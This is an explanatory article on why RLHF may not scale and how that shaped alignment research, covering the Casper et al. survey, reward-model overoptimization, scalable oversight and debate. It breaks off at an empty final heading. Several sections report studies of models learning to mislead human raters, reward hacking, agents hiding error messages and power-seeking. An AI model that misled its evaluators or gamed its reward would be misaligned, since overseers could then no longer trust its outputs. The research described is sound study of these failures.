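# How judging the problems of human-feedback training fundamental shaped alignment research priorities

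## How human-feedback training works and what "it cannot scale" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and the developers of most leading language models adopted it too.

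Since 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also argued that RLHF has a limit, because it needs people who can tell better outputs from worse ones, and AI systems may come to surpass those people. They used this argument to justify research on AI tools that help people evaluate outputs, on the internal workings of models, and on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. How far the argument supports this research depends on what "RLHF cannot scale" means, and understanding that requires knowing where RLHF uses human judgement.

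### From a comparison to a reward

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy, which is the AI model in training. InstructGPT is a well-documented early case, and OpenAI reused its training method for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. All later training started from the resulting model.

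In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparison data was noisy.

The second step turns comparisons into scores. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

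P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes a loss that is large when the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a low probability:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Reward-model training turns a person's choice between two texts into scores that a computer can optimize against. Suppose a rater prefers text A to text B, but the half-trained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The model gives A a probability of σ(−0.6), or 35%, and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss sets the size of the correction, here 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, upward for A and downward for B. If one training step moved the scores by that much, A would score 0.85 and B 0.15. (Real training changes the model's weights, which in turn shifts the scores.) The model would then put the odds on A at about two to one, and the loss would fall to 0.41.

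In the third step the policy writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. The second term penalizes drift. It grows as the policy makes an answer much more likely than the starting model did, and β sets its strength. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has the same form, a preference score minus a weighted measure of drift. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards ordinary text prediction, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

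If A and B in the example were the only possible answers and the starting model gave them equal odds, the best policy under this objective would be e^((0.85 − 0.15)/β) times as likely to give A as B. That is about four times as likely with β at 0.5, and about a thousand times with β at 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference in the reward model into near-certainty in the policy, even when that preference is mistaken.

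The method succeeded in producing answers that people prefer, and raters chose the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as only one part of post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A limit on what raters can judge does not necessarily limit training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. But in RLHF itself, human judgement enters only through the comparisons, and neither formula has a term for whether an answer is correct.

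### Three different failures

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists three worries about depending on human feedback: people might be unable to give accurate enough feedback, they might be fooled, or they might be able to give correct feedback with enough effort but not at the required scale. Casper and colleagues also list these as separate problems. The phrase "RLHF cannot scale" covers all three, but they are different claims with different remedies.

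Suppose an AI agent submits a 5,000-line change to a bank's payment software, and a rater has to say whether it is better than a rival version. Under rare conditions, the change lets a payment go through twice. One way to tell apart the claims that human feedback "cannot scale" is to ask what would happen if the rater had ten times as long.

The extra time does not help if the rater cannot judge the change at all, for example if the agent has redesigned the system around a principle that no engineer at the bank can follow. Hiring more raters does not help either, because they would share the same blind spot and the reward model would learn it. The bank needs some source of judgement other than unaided people, such as a machine-checked proof or an AI evaluator that it has independent reason to trust.

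Direct evidence for this claim is hard to find. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries that a model had written. But somebody had to know about the errors in order to count them, so experiments of this kind compare raters with a better judge and cannot show that every human judge would fail. People may also be able to recognize a flaw that they failed to find. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's suspected flaws in other open-source software and confirmed 90.8% of them. People could evidently confirm flaws that had been missed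 for years once something pointed to the right place. The strong form of the claim, that no amount of time or help would suffice, is for now mostly an extrapolation to systems well beyond human ability.

Now suppose a competent engineer could have spotted the double payment, but training has shaped the code to look right. The agent has learned which tests reviewers usually run, and its code passes them. Giving the reviewer ten times as long may help only a little, because the reviewer would spend it on more of the same checks. Collecting more comparisons from the same reviewers could make the problem worse, since the reward model would fit their habits more closely. The remedy is to change what the reviewer sees or does, or to strengthen the penalty for drift. Changes to the review could include tests that were not used in training, a second AI system that argues against the code change,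 or spot checks by experts with no time limit.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this failure in the laboratory. They had ten students with programming experience spend up to ten minutes on each program and judge whether it was correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Carelessness does not explain the increase, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong ones could still pass every test a student wrote.

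One weakness of the programming half of the study is that Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for what reviewers tend to check. The other half, on questions about long texts, used reward models trained on human judgements and showed the same pattern. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward signal was the cause. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of output. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and in a marketplace test it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language.

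In the remaining case, the engineer would find the double payment after two days of work, but the agent submits fifty such changes a day. Giving the engineer ten times as long would solve the problem for any single change, but the bank can't do that for all of them. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, treats this as the central case, where people would eventually understand any particular action but would take too long to do so. To economize on review, the bank can reduce the work each one takes, choose more carefully which changes to review, or collect fewer but better judgements.

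Software companies already face a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though that measure misses defects that take longer to appear. These engineers were reviewing code for use, not rating it for training, but both tasks are limited by reviewers' time. Nothing suggests that the engineers had lost the ability to judge what they read.

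The claims overlap. If a flaw is so subtle that finding it would cost more than the project's whole budget, then for practical purposes nobody can find it. The claim that evaluators can be fooled also overlaps with the claim that checking costs too much. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that looks sourced, and that preference training skips this expensive step. Similarly, the students in Wen and colleagues' study might have done better with a day per program. A result can therefore support more than one claim, but it still matters which one a research plan relies on, because the claims have different implications for what more time and money would achieve.

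### Two families of remedies

Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI outputs that stay reliable when there are too many outputs, or the outputs are too hard, for people to judge unaided. Most proposals use AI systems for part of the judging, for example by having one model criticize another's answer or having two models debate in front of a human.

Published definitions often leave out the "too many" sense. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Both definitions include a gap in ability, so readers who start from them will tend to assume that the limit is the supervisor's ability.

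Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Anthropic mainly pursues mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can follow. Its researchers hope to one day audit a model much as a programmer reviews code.

Inspecting a model's internals is most appealing where people can be fooled, because the inspector need not take the output at face value. Early evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used this technique to identify the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF. One detector failed to transfer to a new setting, and a better one might still find a signal.

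### Why "fundamental" does not mean "first"

The 2023 survey calls a limitation fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. This definition doesn't cover how much harm the limitation does, whether anything better is available, or when the limitation will start to matter. An argument for prioritizing the problem has to address all three.

A problem can be fundamental without causing much harm. Casper and colleagues class the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, and one of their examples is that long conversations are expensive to rate, so RLHF shapes them less well. The tradeoff is permanent because budgets are always finite. It is a modest problem when a chatbot gets somewhat worse late in a conversation, but it could be a grave one in the review of payment software.

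A limitation can also be too fundamental to be a good research target. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to gather evidence of that and warn others. It aimed its research mainly at scenarios of intermediate difficulty, where it expected the work to change the outcome most. On that reasoning, proof that a problem has no solution would strengthen the case for halting development and weaken the case for funding another attempt to solve it. Research money goes, or should go, to serious problems for which an alternative approach has some prospect of working.

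Timing can reverse the order again. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. Overseers could probably catch a dangerous action by such a system if they spent the whole project's budget on it, but could easily miss it with the budget they have for each action. If so, the cost of oversight becomes a problem before the overseers' ability does. Expecting research on the later problem to take many years could be a reason to start it now, but that expectation needs its own evidence. A problem that RLHF's users could fix with better methods may deserve funding first if the harm is close and nobody is fixing it.

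A laboratory can therefore cite a fundamental limit in support of a project without the project depending on it. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. What limit did the laboratory claim: inability, fooling or cost?
2. What evidence did it have at the time?
3. What did it fund?
4. Did the funding need the limit to be fundamental, or would a merely serious and unsolved problem have justified it?
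5. What is the work still worth if the limit is not fundamental?

Whether the funding depended on a fundamental limit is the easiest of these questions to overlook, because people often justify a project with stronger claims than it needs. An AI critic that points the bank's engineer to the double payment is equally useful whether the engineer was being fooled or was short of time, so a company could pay for it without holding any view about superhuman systems. A method for training models on tasks that no person can judge has a narrower justification, because if the bank's engineers only lacked time, faster review would serve them better.

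## The 2023 survey that sorted RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental

The most systematic attempt to sort RLHF's limits into tractable and fundamental ones is the survey by Casper and colleagues, which first appeared in July 2023. Its 32 authors drew on more than 250 papers to list 23 problems, and labeled each "tractable" or "fundamental". They defend each label in a sentence or two in Appendix B.

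By this count, thirteen of the problems are tractable and ten are fundamental. The tractable ones include biased or malicious raters, careless mistakes, unstable training algorithms, vulnerability to users who try to make a model misbehave, and a loss of variety in the model's outputs. Most of the fundamental ones arise in the early steps of the method, with four concerning human feedback, four the reward model and only two the policy.

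| Fundamental problem | Reason in Appendix B | Qualification in Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well | Human intelligence is limited, so people cannot properly judge superhuman models on complex tasks | None |
| People can be misled, so a policy can game their evaluations | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when training pushes against it | None |
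| The cost of feedback trades off against its quality | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort | None |
| Rich feedback trades off against efficient feedback | Richer annotations take more effort | None |
| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Perfect modelling of context is intractable, and values may not reduce to a reward at all | Marginal: better modelling helps |
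| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | "Trivial" | A limit of AI alignment in general |
| Reward models can generalize badly even from correct labels | A finite sample cannot represent an unlimited range of cases, and real use always differs from training | Marginal: better sampling helps |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | With an imperfect reward model, hacking always remains possible | None |
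| Policies can fail in use even after perfectly correct rewards | The same as for reward models that generalize badly | Marginal: better sampling helps |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is useful to agents | None |

### Two standards behind one label

Casper and colleagues label a problem fundamental, rather than tractable, if overcoming it would mean giving up RLHF. They call this distinction soft, and the reasons in Appendix B support that description. Raters' careless mistakes count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks make them rarer, even though people "can never fully" overcome them. Nearly the same limitation, that people cannot fully overcome human fallibility, is the reason given for labeling the possibility of misleading raters fundamental.

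The distinction is also hard to apply to problems involving money. The survey classes the tradeoff between cost and quality as fundamental because it is unavoidable, but it classes the difficulty of evaluating reward models as tractable because developers can pay for thorough, expensive evaluations. It also classes vulnerability to attack as tractable, although, according to its appendix, no one has yet achieved guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks.

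The labels seem to mix two standards, whether RLHF's users can eliminate a problem and whether they can make it much smaller. Five entries carry the note "marginal", two of them labeled tractable (careless mistakes and vulnerability to attack) and three labeled fundamental. If elimination had been the only standard, the two marginal tractable problems would have been labeled fundamental, making at least 12 fundamental problems and at most 11 tractable ones. If reduction had been the only standard, the three marginal fundamental problems would have been labeled tractable, leaving at most seven fundamental ones.

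The September 2023 version adds to the confusion because it is almost certainly missing a "not". In a sentence that appears in both the main text and Appendix B, the survey states that better practice can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, and then that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The next sentence concludes that developers should avoid these problems by not using RLHF, or compensate for them with other safety measures, which would make no sense if RLHF could solve them. The survey's closing discussion has the opposite wording, and Casper wrote in a summary that same month that some of RLHF's problems "cannot fully be solved".

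Most of the ten problems are also not specific to RLHF. Any reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward can lead to reward hacking, any trained system can fail in conditions its training did not cover, and all data collection has a limited budget. The two problems that depend most directly on human judgement, that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks and that they can be misled, are also the closest to the laboratories' arguments.

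Even for these two, the label depends on what counts as RLHF. A rater who reads an AI system's criticism of an answer before choosing still supplies human feedback, so the method keeps all three of its steps, and Casper and colleagues list such assistance among the ways of addressing RLHF's challenges. If it let people judge work they otherwise couldn't, the problem would have been tractable by the survey's own criterion. In Appendix B, Casper and colleagues say only that a solution would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does", which doesn't settle whether training with assisted raters is still RLHF.

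### Misled raters

The 2023 survey's entry on misled raters rested mostly on signs that models sound confident when they are wrong and that people reward confidence. Wen and colleagues tested the problem directly a year later. Their programming experiment used a stand-in for human ratings, so the study's value as a test of RLHF itself depends heavily on its other half.

In that half, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The model was trained in two versions, one with a general reward model built from the votes of visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots, and the other with a reward model built for this task. Neither version improved correctness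 much. With the general reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the task-specific one, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as grounds for agreeing.

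This half of the study now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training pipeline cut passages off after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and in 86–88% of cases the cut version no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. So the policy could rarely learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not distinguish a correct answer from a well-argued wrong one. When they reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

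They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own control run only partly supports this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may therefore have removed the hacking. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

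The programming half had a milder version of the fault. The pipeline cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged the dense, tangled code that students found hard to check. The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, adds that it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect on programming. Wen and colleagues reply there that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents.

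That reply is somewhat persuasive as a description of hurried raters, but it gives less support to the original claim that misleading behaviour emerges from standard practice. Nobody in the exchange disputes that there is an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept it in theory and point out that it has already caused trouble in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The rerun casts doubt on how often the incentive leads to misleading behaviour. Once the policy could do the task and the reward model had access to the evidence, giving correct answers was apparently the easier way to earn a high reward. This is little reassurance for tasks that the evaluator cannot check even with all the evidence, but it does suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on engineering choices within RLHF.

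### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it much more precisely than anyone has measured the problem of misled raters. Because human ratings are expensive, these OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

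They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from the starting model. Let KL be the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm in the drift penalty, and let d be its square root. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the curve for reinforcement learning was

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

They also tried a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. There the curve was

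R(d) = d (α − β d)

Here α reflects how much the gold score gains from early optimization, and β reflects how quickly further optimization against the proxy erodes that gain. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. A small reduction in β therefore raises the peak a lot. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5. Reducing β by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to d = 6.4 and raises it by a quarter. In the experiments, β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, while α hardly changed.

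The survey's label of "fundamental" holds under this test in a narrow sense. For any β above zero, enough optimization eventually erases the gain, and in theory the loss has no limit. But developers can stop optimizing before then, and they can change where the gain peaks. Adding comparisons helped once there were about 2,000, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and his co-authors found no explicit law for the amount of data.

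Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training. If they split the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log (d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is β d log k higher than with a single round. In the example with β = 0.4, four rounds would more than double the gold score at d = 4.5. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they expect the result to fail when the rounds become very short.

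The penalty for drift slowed the policy down, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The experimenters warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

More reassuringly, a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both policies are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they caution against extrapolating to systems that can.

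The experiment also cannot detect a rater who is wrong, because the gold model is correct by definition. It measures only how badly a proxy copies its rater. Better reward models would reduce the error that Gao and colleagues measured, but a perfect copy of a gullible rater would still reward answers that fool that rater.

Later work suggests that leaving RLHF would not by itself eliminate the overoptimization curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, which places them outside RLHF under the survey's definition. With GPT-4's judgments used in place of human preferences, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The survey's criterion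 identifies problems that cannot be overcome without leaving RLHF, but leaving may not be enough to overcome them.

Engineering can still make a large difference, because a modest gain in the reward model's accuracy could prevent a large loss from reward hacking. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that this loss grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's errors, and also as developers weaken the penalty for drift.

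Reward hacking may affect a model's behavior beyond the task where it starts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to exploit the company's own coding training environments went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks. This makes reward hacking a more serious danger of reinforcement learning in general, with or without human raters.

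### Partial observability

Raters often cannot see everything relevant, which the survey treats as a tractable problem. In one of its examples, people trained a robotic hand by watching flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because from there it looked like it was grasping the object. The remedy in Appendix B is to give evaluators all the information the policy has, although presenting it clearly may be hard.

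*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when nobody applies the remedy. The rater sees only some observations and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, but compares expected values under that belief instead of the true values.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and that a rater who sees no errors puts the chance of success at 80%. A failure with a visible error then scores −1, while a failure with a hidden error scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The user is equally badly off, but training favours hiding the error. More comparisons from the same rater would only reinforce the wrong scores in the reward model.

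Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose a policy looks best to the rater but is not. Compared with the truly best policy, it must either make the rater overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation, or sacrifice some actual performance to look good, which they call overjustification. An agent that fills its log with needless detail to reassure the user is overjustifying its work.

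They also asked whether developers could correct for the blind spots by modelling the rater's beliefs. The rater's comparisons reveal only averages of the true values, weighted by those beliefs, so developers can't detect a change in the values that leaves the averages the same. When developers know the beliefs exactly, the comparisons sometimes leave no ambiguity about the values, but sometimes leave enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

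None of this refutes the "tractable" label, because the survey's remedy removes the assumption the theorems depend on. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is some evidence that the remedy works. Most of the rise in accuracy came from giving the missing passages to both the policy and the reward model, since accuracy in the control run without them stayed close to chance. The rerun also suggests that the problem of misled raters, which had looked fundamental, was partly tractable in that study.

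However, the remedy gets harder to apply as the work grows. An agent's log may run to thousands of lines, and a rater who has time to read only a tenth of it is not much better off than one who was given only that tenth. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can amount to partial observability. Solving the tractable problem then involves the tradeoff between cost and quality, which they call fundamental.

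### Attempts at proof

In several papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers try to replace such judgements with theorems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls it an open question whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable. Each result so far depends on assumptions that a developer might be able to avoid.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model their way. It proves that any method that never gives raters a reason to misreport achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare for k raters, even with unlimited data. For a team of 40, like InstructGPT's, the limit is one-fortieth. This worst-case bound is severe, but it matters most where raters care about the outcome and have reason to lie, and contractors hired to rate answers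 about cooking or spreadsheets mostly don't. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about strategic voting. That link to voting also supports the survey's remark that serving a diverse society is a difficulty for alignment in general.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) presents a theorem called "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to the theorem, models will on average promise more compliance with instructions than they deliver. It assumes that the reward depends only on the model's text, that users care only about the model's behaviour, and that behaviour can vary when the text stays the same. It also assumes that training favours helpful-sounding language, which is close to assuming the result. The theorem fits a chatbot rated on its promises quite well, but it no longer applies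 once the reward also depends on what the model did, for example through a record of its actions. In effect, it restates the case for showing raters more.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses training that never makes a possible output impossible, together with safety filters that have limited computing power. RLHF with a drift penalty fits the assumption about training, because the best policy under its objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. This probability is zero only if the starting model's was. But a nonzero probability could mean that a harmful answer appears once in a hundred attempts or once in a trillion, and those are very different problems.

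These theorems clarify what has to change to fix a particular failure. They don't establish that human judgement stops being useful once an AI system passes some level of ability, which the strongest versions of the case against RLHF depend on.

### When the survey appeared and what it recommended

The survey came out at the end of July 2023, too late to have caused the laboratories' early plans. OpenAI had published its plan for alignment research in August 2022, Anthropic had set out its views in March 2023, and OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in early July. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey in December.

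The laboratories' research also had some influence on the survey. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 experiment on errors in summaries and Anthropic's paper of the same year on measuring scalable oversight as evidence that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks. Both came out of the research programmes that the "fundamental" label might seem to justify, so the survey's agreement with the laboratories on this point is not fully independent support for them.

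Casper and colleagues mainly advise developers to use several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous outputs and fail independently, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same outputs, the second check adds nothing. They warn that independent measures may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

The survey discusses help from AI evaluators as one measure, with reservations. In three experiments it cites, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Someone would also first have to make sure the AI evaluator was itself aligned. The survey's other suggestions include training against deliberately hostile inputs, outside audits, interpretability, and disclosure of how companies choose raters and test reward models. It does not rank the 23 problems by severity or urgency, so a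 laboratory would have needed other grounds for deciding what to fund first.

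## OpenAI's 2022 plan and the bet on AI-assisted evaluation

Almost a year before the survey appeared, OpenAI built a research plan around one of the problems the survey would call fundamental. In *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that RLHF "has a fundamental limitation", because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what AI systems do. They thought people were still fairly good at this, but that models would come to do work that is much harder to evaluate, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

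The plan had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people, while people reviewed its work.

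OpenAI used "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the survey did. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for AI with general human-level abilities, but it called the method a core building block of the proposals it found most promising. It wanted to keep RLHF and repair it by giving raters better help.

The plan also did not separate inability, fooling and cost. The large codebase could be an example of inability or of cost. OpenAI worried that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear, which is fooling. Its first example of a remedy addressed cost. People who don't know a book take a long time to evaluate a summary of it, so OpenAI had trained a model to write chapter summaries for them.

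OpenAI also cited a model that browsed the web and supplied quotations and links to help people check facts. On simple questions, people already preferred its answers to human-written ones. Another model criticized summaries, which raised the number of flaws people found by 50%. OpenAI was also putting together a set of coding tasks that unaided people could not evaluate reliably. These results were early signs that the remedies might work, but not evidence that RLHF was close to its limit. OpenAI reported in the same document that there were still plenty of easy gains to be made by training models on human feedback.

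Leike and his co-authors acknowledged that the plan could fail. An AI assistant might amplify its own subtle biases or weaknesses. The transition to more powerful systems might be so abrupt that lessons from InstructGPT no longer applied. The hardest part of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, and the weakest model able to help with alignment research might already be dangerous. They also admitted investing too little in interpretability.

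Both the worry and the remedies were older than RLHF's use in chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, named scalable oversight as a research problem. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed two remedies, iterated amplification and debate, and a DeepMind team led by Leike proposed a third, recursive reward modeling. At the time, the best-known demonstrations of RLHF were in video games and simulated robots. In one small example, a robotic hand had already fooled people by only appearing to grasp an object, but no model's work was too advanced for people to judge. The belief that people would become unable to judge models' work therefore began as an extrapolation, and the 2022 plan applied it to language models.

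### How the remedies are supposed to work

Recursive reward modeling, OpenAI's main direction in 2022, applies RLHF repeatedly. Developers start with a task that people can judge unaided, such as summarizing one chapter, and train a model to do it. That model helps people judge something harder. For example, to rate a summary of a whole novel, they read the model's chapter summaries instead of the novel. Developers use these ratings to train a new reward model, and use that to train a new policy, which can help people judge a still harder task.

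Reading summaries instead of the full text can save a rater hours. A novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, while thirty chapter summaries of 150 words each take 18 minutes. But the risk of an error grows with the number of summaries. If each has a 2% chance of misreporting something important, the chance that at least one of the thirty does so is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and a rater who has read only the summaries may not notice.

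Iterated amplification starts with the question instead of the evaluation of an answer. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly and repeat the process with the improved model.

In debate, two copies of a model compete by defending different answers to the same question. They take turns making arguments and attacking each other's, and then a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but only has to decide which debater argued better. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

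Take the bank from earlier, whose engineer has to review a 5,000-line change to its payment software. The question is whether the change could ever let a payment go through twice. A debate might go as follows:

1. Debater A answers no, because every payment carries a unique number and the software rejects any number it has already seen.
2. Debater B answers yes. If the connection drops after the money leaves but before the software records the number, the software tries again.
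3. A replies that the second attempt reuses the old number, and cites the line that does this.
4. B replies that this line covers only card payments, and cites another line that gives a bank transfer a new number when it is retried.

The engineer now has to read about twenty lines. If B is right about them, B wins, and training makes A's kind of answer less likely. The engineer does not have to know where to look, because B has an incentive to find the right place.

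Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave a theoretical argument for this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). If each debater has ten possible replies at each of eight turns, there are 100 million possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That one can be enough if both sides play perfectly, because when one side makes a false claim, the other can steer the debate to a point where the judge can see that it is false. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, which have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger and which includes many questions about who wins a game. But the result depends on perfect play, and real debaters may fail to find the winning reply.

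### What the experiments tested

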